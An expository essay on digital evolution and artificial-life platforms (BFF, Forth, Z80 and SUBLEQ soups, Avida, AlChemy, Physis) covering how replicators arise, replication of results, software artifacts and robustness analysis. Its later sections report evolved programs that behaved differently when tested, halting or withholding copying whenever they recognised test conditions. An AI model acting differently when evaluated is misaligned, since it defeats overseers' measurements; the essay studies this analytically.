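Self-replicators arose quickly in the first version of Forth because one of its instructions copies a byte to the same place on the partner's tape. At the start of a program, this instruction copies itself, so a single byte is a replicator. A random soup of 131,072 programs should contain about 512 that start with it. Replicators that copied the whole tape then evolved from this one-byte version.

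The same instruction set produced no replicators on the single tape in either of two adaptations, although a hand-written replicator placed there filled the tape and persisted. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no version of Forth that worked in both arrangements without changes, so the result depended on the combination of language and layout. In BFF, the result on the single tape also depended on where the heads started. Trivial replicators without loops took over if both heads started at the instruction pointer, and looping ones arose only if one head started at least about 12 bytes away.

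The Z80 result is evidence against Ray's view that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve. However, the simulator made Z80 code more forgiving than usual. Addresses wrapped around the 32 bytes of the joined tape, so no program could reach outside it. The stack pointer started at the end of the tape, so any instruction that pushed a number onto the stack wrote into the partner's half. The first Z80 replicators copied themselves this way. Later replicators, which used the processor's instructions for copying blocks of memory, usually replaced them.

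### Why SUBLEQ produced none

SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. It can perform any computation, but it cannot copy a number directly. To copy x, a program can do this:

1. Subtract a spare cell from itself, which leaves 0.
2. Subtract x from the spare cell, which leaves −x.
3. Subtract the destination from itself, which leaves 0.
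4. Subtract the spare cell from the destination, which leaves x.

Each SUBLEQ instruction takes three bytes, so this method needs 12 bytes of code to copy one byte, plus more to update the addresses and jump back to copy the next. The shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant of SUBLEQ in which an instruction can store the difference between two numbers in a third location, and wrote a 25-byte replicator for it.

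When a soup was seeded with one of these replicators, replicators often took over quickly. From a random start, both soups were still almost completely random after billions of executions. Evolution never began in SUBLEQ, whereas Redcode populations in Avida that started from a hand-written ancestor survived but hardly evolved.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that SUBLEQ's shortest replicator was too long to arise by chance. They acknowledge that length is not the only difference between SUBLEQ and the other languages. BFF programs that can't replicate still copy bytes around, which changes what the soup contains, whereas nothing in the SUBLEQ soups changed the mix of programs. The variant with a 25-byte replicator could not show which difference mattered, because 25 bytes is still far too long. A particular sequence of 25 bytes appears once in about 10⁶⁰ random sequences of that length.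 A variant with a replicator of four or five bytes would be a better test, since billions of executions might find one.

In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved that a system can be capable of any computation and still be unable to support non-trivial replicators. Their example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same rule. SUBLEQ, by contrast, supports replicators, but they don't arise in the soup.

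### First appearance and takeover

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, re-examined the claim that interaction is what produces replicators. Two of the five authors, including Agüera y Arcas, had also worked on the 2024 paper. By then they had a detector that could test a single program:

1. It joins the program to a partner made of random bytes and runs the pair.
2. It takes whatever is now in the partner's half, joins that to new random bytes and runs it again, for five runs in all.
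3. It repeats the whole chain with different random bytes and compares the final tapes. If at least 48 of the 64 bytes agree often enough, both with the original program and between the offspring, it counts the program as a replicator.

The threshold is below 64 because many replicators leave a few unimportant bytes uncopied. Knierim and colleagues report that the results were nearly the same for any threshold above about 20.

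With this detector, they compared the soup with a search that generates random programs and never lets them interact. The table shows how many programs they tested on average before finding the first replicator. For the soup, each interaction counts as two programs because it can change both.

| Source of programs | Programs tested | Soup's figure divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5,000,000 | 1 |
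| Random, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 | 0.17 |
| Random, with the byte frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 | 2.9 |
| Random, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 | 11 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 53 |

(The paper gives the last ratio as about 25, but that divides the soup's 2.5 million interactions by a number of programs.)

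The soup did about six times better than blind sampling, but worse than sampling from a better mix of bytes. Uniformly random programs contain few instructions. In the 2024 version of BFF, for example, a random 64-byte program has two or three on average. The byte 64 helps by making it easier for the heads to start exactly one program length apart, so that each byte lands in the right place in the partner.

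These comparisons favour random sampling in one respect, because it replaces every byte each time, whereas a soup interaction changes only about 1 to 2 per cent of them. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tested a process that mutated each byte with a fixed probability. At rates of 1 to 2 per cent, it needed 200 to 440 million programs when all bytes were equally likely and 10 to 19 million with the soup's own byte frequencies, compared with 5 million for the soup. Only the two hand-designed mixes needed fewer programs than the soup, at 2.1 to 4.1 million without the extra byte and 0.5 to 1 million with it.

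So random mutation finds replicators faster than the soup if the experimenter already knows which bytes are useful. Knierim and colleagues point out that a good mix of bytes was not hard to design. Still, someone who did not know the language would do better to run the soup, where a successful replicator also multiplies and so becomes easier to find.

They also tested whether replicators had to be assembled in stages from pieces that had been copied together earlier. They cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set number of stages. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later, but no longer took over. Even when copying was banned altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, a replicator arose in 40 per cent of runs within 50 million epochs.

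This weakens the 2024 claim that self-modification and interaction are the main reason replicators arise. The 2024 controls measured takeovers, so they could not separate the first appearance of a replicator from its spread. The basic result still holds, because replicators do arise from random code without an ancestor, a fitness function or mutation. Takeover still requires interaction, since programs that never meet cannot overwrite each other.

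The new result may not apply to other languages. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a simple machine language designed so that replicators can arise only after earlier interactions. Those interactions involve an operation that the replicator itself does not use. In such a language, interaction matters for the first appearance of replicators too.

### Random search in Avida

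Researchers had already found replicators in Avida by random search. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, examined a billion random genomes of 15 instructions and found 75 that could replicate. Only 22 copied themselves exactly. The other 53 always made the same copying mistakes, but their descendants eventually included exact replicators.

*Origin of life in a digital microcosm* reports an exhaustive search of shorter genomes. None of the roughly 8 billion seven-instruction genomes could replicate, but 914 of the 209 billion eight-instruction genomes could. This is about one in 228 million, compared with one in 13 million for the 15-instruction genomes. Self-replicators were probably more common among the longer genomes because these had more room for the necessary instructions.

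These counts show that one known replicator is a poor guide to how common replicators are in a language. Replicators the length of Avida's hand-written 15-instruction ancestor are about 10¹⁴ times as common as they would be if the ancestor were the only one. If it were the only one, a thousand processors testing a million genomes per second each would need about 50,000 years to find it. The estimate for SUBLEQ could be wrong in the same way. But even if replicators in the 25-byte variant were 10¹⁴ times as common as one exact sequence, only about one random sequence in 10⁴⁶ would replicate.

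Both searches found the same two main classes of replicator. One class has a copy loop at the start of its genome, marked by a particular pair of instructions. Most members of the other class have no separate copy loop and run through the whole genome again for each instruction they copy. In LaBar and colleagues' experiments, the second class improved its copying speed more, but only one of its 62 members evolved a logic operation in all ten of its populations, compared with seven of the 12 members of the first class.

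This trade-off disappeared in the experiments with eight-instruction replicators, where the first class gained more fitness and was also the only one to evolve logic operations. The likely reason is that genomes could grow in these experiments, whereas LaBar and colleagues had fixed the length at 15 in the ones that showed the trade-off. Members of the first class grew longer, which gave them room for new functions. A biologist who used only the fixed-length setting might have concluded that early replicators have to trade speed against innovation.

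How often replicators arise may also affect which kind survives. If they are rare, the first to appear may determine what evolves later, but if they are common, competition may matter more. In another experiment, all 914 eight-instruction replicators competed in the same population. In 131 of 200 runs, the most common type at the end descended from one of the three that were fittest at the start.

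### What the host machine supplies

Cotler and colleagues argue that replication in systems like these is less impressive than it looks because the simulator does most of the construction. A program mainly copies its own description, and the simulator turns that copy into a working organism.

This criticism applies well to Avida. All 914 eight-instruction replicators contain the same three instructions, which allocate memory, copy an instruction and divide. The copy instruction also moves the read and write heads forward, and dividing gives the daughter its own processor, as in Tierra. LaBar and colleagues even set Avida to allocate exactly the 15 places a daughter needed.

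The soups supply less, but they still cut the tape in the right place and execute whatever they find in each half. For contrast, Cotler and colleagues cite the mathematician John von Neumann's self-replicator, a pattern in a cellular automaton that contains its own machinery for building a copy. Estimates of its size range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. (Later researchers designed much smaller patterns, including one of 86 cells.)

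Given this criticism, the agreement between BFF, Forth and Z80 suggests that copying arises readily on machines that handle construction, but it gives little evidence of how readily the machinery for construction would arise. The host's help alone does not explain the results, because the SUBLEQ soups also joined, ran and split programs automatically, and no replicators appeared. An instruction that copies or moves data directly seems to matter as well.

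### Replicators that also solve problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues added tasks to a Z80 soup. Several of them had worked on the 2024 paper, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, divided into 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n.

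Before an interaction, the simulator ran the program alone on three inputs. It put each input in register D and read the answer from another register. A program that got all three right interacted with probability 1, before any penalty for running time. A program that failed interacted with probability 0.3. Passing the test gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the simulator did not copy it.

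The first replicators to spread loaded two bytes at a time and pushed them into the partner's half. They had no loop, so their copying code filled all 32 bytes, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators using LDIR, the Z80's repeating block-copy instruction, then replaced them. A basic LDIR replicator needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for solving the task. It also survives mutation better, because 88 per cent of random single-byte changes miss the copying code. LDIR replicators took over even without tasks, but more slowly.

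Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. A different replicator evolved, based on LDD, which copies one byte at a time. It had to build its own loop, and the version they tested used 11 bytes. With tasks, it consistently replaced the earlier type. Without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs, even though every selected program then interacted. Disabling the instructions therefore changed how replication worked and how fast it improved, but did not prevent it.

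In another experiment, they penalized programs for running too long during the test. A program that passed interacted with probability 1 − C × k ÷ 512, where k is the average number of instructions it executed in the test and C is the strength of the penalty. If C is 0.7, a program that uses all 512 permitted steps has a probability of 0.3, the same as a program that fails. One that stops after 50 steps has a probability of 0.93.

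Programs commonly evolved to halt once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they halted during the test but kept running when they interacted with a partner, where running time carried no penalty and they needed time to copy themselves. They distinguished the two situations by register D, which held a non-zero number for 15 of the 16 possible test inputs but always held zero in interactions. This behavior became more common as the penalty increased, although the correlation was weak (0.21). Cicala and colleagues had created this cue when they set the registers, and putting random numbers in D during interactions would probably have removed it.

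Populations needed migration between niches to solve harder polynomials. By default, 5 per cent of partners came from anywhere in the population, and the rest were neighbours in the same niche. With no migration, populations solved only first-order polynomials, and when half the partners came from anywhere, they did worse than at 5 per cent. In separate runs, Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a single task, so 32 times as many programs worked on it. These populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even when nearly correct answers earned partial credit.

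Migration helped because programs that had solved an easier task could spread to niches with harder ones. This resembles Lenski and colleagues' result in Avida, where EQU never evolved unless simpler operations also earned rewards. The choice of intermediate tasks also mattered. Cicala and colleagues compared two sequences of tasks set one after another. A sequence based on the ancestry of earlier successes (2n, then n² + n, then 2n² + n and so on) worked better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one that went from n to n² to n³.

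Finally, they let the simulator do the copying, as a standard evolutionary algorithm does, so programs no longer needed copying code. The populations then solved more of the hard tasks. When programs had to copy themselves, solutions to the same task came from a wider range of niches, and a higher mutation rate did not explain the difference. This variety did not help them solve more tasks. Built-in copying worked better for an engineer who only wants solutions, but it would have hidden the changes in how programs replicate.

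## Replication on other platforms and software errors

A researcher who doubts a result in digital evolution can rerun the original program, write a new program from the published description, or test the claim in a different model. These checks catch different mistakes. Suppose genomes shrink on some platform because a coding error occasionally drops the last instruction of a daughter. Rerunning the program with new seeds will produce the same shrinkage. A new program written from the published rules probably won't contain the error, so its genomes will keep their length. If the code is correct and genomes shrink because the rules delete instructions more often than they insert them, the new program will reproduce the result, and only a model with different mutation rules will show that it depends on those rules.

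Rerunning the original program is still useful because it can show whether a published run was typical and whether the publication left out a setting that mattered.

Replicating a result in a different model tests it most thoroughly, but a disagreement is hard to interpret. The new model may have errors of its own, or it may lack a condition on which the result depends. For instance, the template-matching rule seems to have mattered only while Avida's organisms had to measure their own length.

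### AlChemy thirty years later

Walter Fontana and Leo Buss introduced AlChemy, short for "algorithmic chemistry", in the early 1990s to study how organized systems arise from simple parts. Its objects are expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can take other functions as inputs. It has no genomes or processors. A run starts with a soup of random expressions. In each collision, the program picks two at random, applies one to the other, simplifies the result and adds it to the soup. It then removes a random expression.

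The identity function, written λx.x, returns whatever it receives, so applying it to another expression copies that expression. Fontana and Buss reported that simple copying functions like this one normally took over. When they banned copying, they found sets of expressions that kept producing one another, although no member copied itself. They called these sets organizations and combined some of them into larger ones.

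Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, recompiled the original source code, which the Santa Fe Institute still hosted. They changed only what a modern compiler required, such as adding missing headers and renaming a conflicting function. Any error in how the original program simplified expressions would therefore remain in the recompiled version.

With copying banned, organizations appeared as before. In one run of 500,000 collisions, four expressions had displaced all the others after about 35,000 collisions and remained until the end. Those four could collide in 16 ordered pairs. Twelve pairs produced a member of the set, and the program blocked the other four pairs because they would have made copies.

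Without the ban, the results differed from the original ones. Many of the 1,000 runs ended with only a few kinds of expression, but others kept tens or hundreds. One run stayed at about 380 kinds, even though Mathis and colleagues repeatedly added 100 random expressions. Most such soups did not collapse into identity functions alone, even after the team replaced 90 per cent of their expressions with the identity function.

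A short calculation helps to explain this. If 90 per cent of the soup consists of identity functions, there are four kinds of collision:

| Collision | Share of collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity applied to identity | 81% | Identity |
| Identity applied to another expression | 9% | A copy of the other expression |
| Another expression applied to identity | 9% | Depends on the expression |
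| Two other expressions | 1% | Depends on the expressions |

The program removes an identity function 90 per cent of the time. Even if every collision in the third row produced an identity function, the first three rows would only just replace the losses. The identity function does not easily take over because it copies its competitors. However, Mathis and colleagues counted a soup as surviving if it contained anything besides the identity function, and the survivors of large disturbances often barely resembled the original organization.

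Larger organizations were also harder to make than the early examples might suggest. Mathis and colleagues combined 455 pairs of organizations. Both persisted in about 5 per cent of cases, one dominated in 27 per cent, and neither survived in 68 per cent.

The most serious problem was how the program generated its first expressions. Mathis and colleagues wrote a second generator and made 25 runs with each, using five starting soups and five seeds per soup, all with copying banned. The original generator led to varied organizations, but with the new one the soup quickly collapsed until only the identity function was left. Other expressions kept producing it, and once formed it hardly reacted.

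Mathis and colleagues suspect that the cause is the treatment of free variables, meaning variables that no function in the expression gives a value. Both generators remove them by adding a function, but in different places. The original generator adds it at the front of the whole expression, which tends to produce functions with many arguments. The new one adds it directly before the variable, which turns x into λx.x. This puts identity functions in the starting expressions, which could explain why identity functions later filled the soup. But the generators also build expressions of different shapes, so a proper test would change only the treatment of free variables.

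Someone who rewrote AlChemy from a description that mentioned only "random expressions" could easily have chosen the second kind of generator and reported a failed replication. Mathis and colleagues had the original code but still had to infer one setting. When they left free variables in the expressions, a single trivial expression usually took over, so they concluded that Fontana and Buss must have used the option that removes free variables.

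Other researchers have tested AlChemy's broader claim in different models. *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) uses combinatory logic, another formal system for computation, and reports that complex structures also emerge there. It notes that each level of organization in AlChemy appeared only after outside intervention. Such work can support the idea that mutually producing sets arise easily, but it cannot show whether AlChemy's code contains errors.

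### Survival of the flattest in Avida and in viruses

A genotype that copies itself slowly but tolerates mutation can displace a faster, more fragile one when mutation is frequent, but loses to it when mutation is rare.

To see why, suppose a fast genotype makes 1.5 copies for every copy a slow one makes. Nine-tenths of mutations are lethal to the fast genotype and half are lethal to the slow one. All other mutations have no effect. If each offspring has U mutations on average, the share of offspring without a lethal mutation is e^(−0.9U) for the fast genotype and e^(−0.5U) for the slow one.

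| Mutations per offspring (U) | Surviving offspring, fast genotype | Surviving offspring, slow genotype |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke and colleagues tested this in Avida. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower genotype won once the rate was high enough. This is strong evidence for the effect in Avida, because they had picked the pairs in which the slower genotype had the greatest disadvantage in copying speed.

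Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, set two conditions for direct proof in living things. Which competitor wins has to depend on the mutation rate, and researchers have to measure how mutations affect each competitor.

They met both conditions with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. Population A grew faster and outcompeted population B under normal conditions, but B outcompeted A when they added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical also improved B's performance against A. To measure the effects of mutations, they kept 24 lineages from each population as small as possible for about 25 generations, so that selection could remove few harmful mutations. Fitness fell much further in the lineages from A than in those from B.

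The virus result agrees with the one from Avida, but the cause may be partly different. Harmful mutations were not significantly rarer in B than in A, but on average they did about a seventh as much damage. In Avida, by contrast, mutations with no effect often became more common, and Edlund and Adami found that the vital parts of the genome became less dependent on each other, often with some loss of copying speed. Sanjuán and colleagues point out that in a classical model, average fitness depends on how often harmful mutations occur but not on how harmful they are, so such a model could not explain B's success.

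The experiment used a single pair of virus populations, so it shows that the effect can occur in a virus but not how common it is. Sanjuán and colleagues also cite an experiment with viroids, small infectious RNAs that cause plant diseases. A slow but highly variable viroid did better against a faster one when the plants received ultraviolet radiation. *Results from the Simulation Model of Competing Bit String Populations* represents the two viroids as strings of bits. In this model, the slower type had the higher average fitness once the mutation rate passed 0.059. *In-Host Flat-like Quasispecies* describes infections in patients that look like populations of robust genotypes, but it is much weaker evidence because it includes no competitions.

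The effect almost never appeared in another model. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes contests between robust and fragile populations with similar overall replication rates. The fragile population won quickly in every pairing except one, in which the mutation rate was very close to the fragile population's error threshold, the rate above which mutation overwhelms selection and the population loses its best sequences. This fits the original claim, which applies only when mutation is frequent enough, but a researcher who tested only one moderate rate could easily have concluded that the effect was peculiar to Avida.

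### Several processors in one program

Testing a claim on another platform changes much more than the processor. The original plan for Physis would have avoided this. In *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv explain that they wanted one program that could run the processors of Tierra, Avida and a third platform, Primordial Soup, and measure them all the same way.

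They replaced this plan with a more ambitious one, in which the processor could also evolve. A Physis genome begins with a description of the organism's processor. The string RRSSSBSS, for example, specifies two registers and two stacks, one with three places and the other with two. The genome also defines each instruction as a sequence of simpler built-in ones. Physis builds the processor from this description and then executes the rest of the genome on it, so mutations can change the processor as well as the program.

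Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv wrote two ancestors that copied themselves by the same method on different processors. They made five runs of each experiment, with up to 20,000 organisms and 200,000 updates. These are the results without rewards for tasks:

| Ancestor's processor | Cycles to copy, ancestor | Average cycles to copy, evolved organisms (second offspring) |
|---|---|---|
| Four registers | 857 | 414 |
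| Two registers and a stack | 1,369 | 662 |

Copying time halved on both processors, so the slower design still took 1.6 times as long as the faster one. Populations could change the structure of their processors, and variants appeared, but at least 90 per cent of organisms always had the ancestor's structure. The definitions of the instructions changed much more, especially when organisms earned rewards for calculations, because the ancestors had no instructions for input or output.

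Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv concluded that evolvable processors had at least as much evolutionary potential as fixed ones. They did only five runs per experiment, so they could have detected only a large difference.

A shared program like the one they first planned would make it much easier to tell how the processor affects the results. However, an error in the scheduler or in the code that measures fitness would affect every processor, and their results might agree because of it. A shared program would therefore be more useful alongside independently written platforms than in place of them.

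### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Some errors in digital evolution look like discoveries. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects many examples, which its organizers selected from 90 submissions. The examples show what can go wrong but not how often, and they include only errors that somebody noticed.

In an Avida experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to study how genomes evolve to tolerate mutation, while keeping organisms from also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

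Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment, which rejected only organisms that copied themselves faster than their parents, always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they read those numbers, so they passed the test. Outside the test, with different inputs, they copied themselves quickly.

He then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that earned extra processor time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task in the population.

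Repeating the test would have only partly solved the problem. An organism that performs a task with probability p each time passes k independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With ten tests, an organism that performs the task half the time would pass about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that performs it 5 per cent of the time would pass 60 per cent of the time. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

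### Three sources of error

The fixed inputs made Ofria's measurement faulty. Other artifacts come from coding errors, where the program does not follow its own rules, or from unintended features, where the rules themselves have a consequence nobody foresaw.

A coding error affected Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They produced forces so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score.

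When Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots, their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Very small robots evolved, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. This effect was unintended, but the time-step rule was deliberate, so a new program written from the same rules could well have reproduced it.

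| Source of error | Example | Checks most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Forces that roll over to zero | A second implementation |
| Unintended feature of the rules | Time steps that depend on body size | Changing the suspect rule; a neutral control |
| Faulty measurement | A test that always uses the same inputs | Varied inputs; comparing the test with behaviour in the population |

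A neutral control is a run in which selection does not act on the trait, so any pattern that remains must have another cause. Such a control would help explain a small fin that Peter Krcah found on the back of a simulated swimming creature. The fin looked carefully placed but had no obvious use. It had begun as a large block, and when the block got in the way, mutations shrank it and moved it aside. Krcah's mutation operator could shrink or move a body part but never remove it. Creatures would therefore keep every part they gained even without selection, so the fin did not have to be useful to survive, although selection does explain its small size and position.

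Knocking out parts of a program is more useful for finding out how a result arises. In Avida, a researcher can replace each instruction in turn with one that does nothing. If an organism still earns a reward after losing every instruction that could produce the answer, the fault is probably in the scoring. Knockouts can also reveal real but unexpected causes, as they did in Adrian Thompson's evolved electronic circuit. The main circuit performed worse when he disabled elements that had no connection to it, apparently because they had affected it electromagnetically. The circuit also depended on peculiarities of the chip on which it had evolved, which running it on a second chip would have revealed.

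Faulty measurements distort results more when they also determine which organisms reproduce. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected when replicators took over rather than when they first appeared, which made the results harder to interpret but did not affect what evolved. The sorting task in Avida gave processor time to organisms that may only have echoed their input, so organisms could adapt to the flaw in the score. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv avoided this problem in Physis by using their fitness formula only to observe the populations.

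The random number generator can also introduce errors, and extra replicates may not reveal them. One simple kind of generator multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a power of two. If both constants are odd, the output alternates between odd and even numbers. Suppose a simulator chooses a pair of organisms from 3,600 numbered cells by dividing two successive outputs by 3,600 and taking the remainders. Because 3,600 is even, the remainders also alternate, so one organism always comes from an odd-numbered cell and the other from an even-numbered one. Two organisms in odd-numbered cells can never be paired, whatever the seed. Repeating the runs with a different type of generator would expose the problem.

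Researchers are more likely to make these checks when a result looks too good. Feldt became suspicious because his solutions appeared so quickly. An error that produces a plausible result, such as a modest rise in diversity, is much easier to miss.

### When an exploit is a valid result

Some results that look like artifacts are sound. Babak Hodjat's system evolved programs for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one selected input signal. The programs seemed to have too few rules to work, and Hodjat expected to find a fault in the scoring, but they gave the right answer in every possible case. They needed few rules because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. The solutions were valid on that software but might fail on a system that evaluated rules in a different order.

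In another case, a student, Antoine Frénoy, nearly dismissed a result as a peculiarity of Aevol. Researchers had evolved organisms that secreted a molecule which helped their neighbours, and then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon stopped secreting the molecule, but a few continued, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. In these populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes for the organism's own metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion would usually damage the metabolic genes too. Frénoy did not know that overlapping genes exist in nature until colleagues told him. Their existence makes the result relevant to biology, although how often genes overlap in Aevol still depends on how the platform encodes them.

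Whether an exploit is an artifact depends on the claim it is used to support. Feldt's early solutions are useless as designs for aircraft brakes, but they show that selection favours whatever raises the score. Ofria's organisms spoiled an experiment on mutational robustness, but they are good evidence that selection can produce organisms that behave differently during a test. Some programs in Cicala and colleagues' Z80 soup also halted only during the test, so an error peculiar to Avida's code is unlikely to explain the behaviour. In both systems, the experimenters supplied inputs that distinguished the test from normal conditions, so neither result shows that such behaviour would evolve without a reliable cue.

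## When agreement between models is evidence

At high mutation rates, slow but robust genotypes beat fast, fragile ones both in Avida and in a virus. Most people would count that agreement as evidence that the effect is general. But Tierra and Avida agree about many things because Avida's designers copied parts of Tierra, and that agreement is much weaker evidence. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to tell the two cases apart. They call the search for results that hold across different models "robustness analysis".

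### Independent lies

A faithful model of several evolving species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements. Levins (1966) pointed out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that nobody could solve such a model or make sense of the solution. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or the simplification.

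Levins's remedy was to build several models of the same problem that shared one biological assumption but made different simplifications. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on any single simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* connects the phrase with old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, and adds that Levins never meant the method to guarantee the truth.

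Levins's example of a robust result was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments and another had a continuous range. Both ignored genetics and assumed that evolution moves a population towards the best available state, so he built a third model that included a gene. The third model was useful because it dropped an assumption that the first two shared.

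Levins also described an agreement between models that proves little. The logistic equation and a model of many predators and prey both imply that species with a high growth rate, r, have smaller populations on average. In the logistic equation, a population grows until it reaches K, the number its environment can support. Levins traced both results to a shared feature, that a high r speeds up a population's fall when it is too large as well as its growth when it is small. He had good reason to distrust the result, because a small addition to the logistic equation can reverse it. If predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

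### Settings, rules and platforms

Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science, later turned Levins's idea into a four-step procedure. The modeller finds a result that several models share, looks for the common structure that produces it, works out what that structure corresponds to in the world, and tests when the structure fails to produce the result. The conclusion is conditional, stating that if the structure is present and nothing interferes, the result will follow.

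Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, applied this to a claim about poisons that kill both predators and prey. In the simplest predator-prey equations, prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. At equilibrium, the number of prey is proportional to m and the number of predators is proportional to r. A poison that kills both at rate d changes m to m + d and r to r − d, so prey increase and predators decrease. If r is 0.5, m is 0.3 and d is 0.1, prey increase by a third and predators decrease by a fifth.

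Weisberg and Reisman distinguished three kinds of robustness, according to whether a result survives a change in the model's parameter values, in the causes it includes, or in how it represents the population. They tested the last kind by replacing equations for whole populations with simulations of individual animals. All three kinds have counterparts in digital evolution.

| What changes | Counterpart in digital evolution | What happened in an earlier experiment |
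|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Mutation rate | Robust genotypes beat faster ones only when the rate was high |
| Structure | Whether organisms use up resources | Several specialists coexisted where resources ran down |
| Representation | Platform | Only one of four measures of family trees changed in the same direction in all three systems |

The last match is loose because moving from Tierra to Avida alters both structure and representation: it changes the rules for memory, death and processor time as well as the form of the program. A mathematical model of a mechanism already seen on a platform is closer to what Weisberg and Reisman did. Researchers have made such models of genome size, in which large rearrangements limit noncoding DNA as they do in Aevol.

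Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, warn that treating the three kinds as one method hides important differences between them. For example, an experimenter who varies the mutation rate over a wide range learns nothing about what a different scheduler would do. It is also easy to count one model as several. Räz, in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, argues that the models behind the poison result are special cases of one general model. Similarly, Bryson and Ofria's 25 modified machines are better thought of as one platform examined closely than as 25 independent sources of evidence.

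### What a second and third platform add

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to any way of detecting something, including instruments and experiments. If n methods fail independently, and each has a probability p of misleading us, then all of them mislead us with probability pⁿ.

If a false result appears on any one platform with probability 0.3, three independent platforms will all show it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. But if the false result comes from one assumption that all three platforms share, either all of them will show it or none will, and the probability that all three do is still 0.3.

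Real platforms probably lie in between. In the third column of the table, a shared assumption produces the false result with probability 0.1. Each platform can also produce it through causes specific to that platform, and the total probability of the false result on a single platform is still 0.3.

| Platforms | Probability that all show the false result, no shared cause | Partly shared cause | Entirely shared cause |
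|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

With a partly shared cause, the probability never falls below 0.1, however many platforms researchers add. Wimsatt used the term "pseudo-robustness" for agreement that looks independent but isn't.

Agreement between platforms is much stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a biologist gives a result an even chance of being true. She expects a true result to appear on every platform, and a false one to appear on any given platform with probability 0.3. Seeing the result on one platform should raise her estimate to 77 per cent. Seeing it on two more should raise it to 97 per cent if the platforms' errors are independent, but leave it at 77 per cent if all three share the assumption that would produce a false result. In that second case, she would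 learn more from one platform without the assumption. If that platform would show a false result for unrelated reasons with probability 0.3, all four would show it with probability 0.09.

### What Tierra, Avida and their descendants share

The important question is therefore how much Tierra and Avida have in common. Ofria and colleagues note that both use languages that can typically express any computation. This is only one of the features they share, and later systems such as Physis kept many of them.

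| Shared feature | What it might explain | A system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written ancestor | Similar copying methods in every run | BFF, which starts from random bytes |
| Host machine that supplies each daughter's memory and processor | How short a self-copying program can be | Von Neumann's self-replicator |
| Organisms use their own processor time to copy themselves | Selection for short genomes and efficient copy loops | Aevol, whose software copies the genome |
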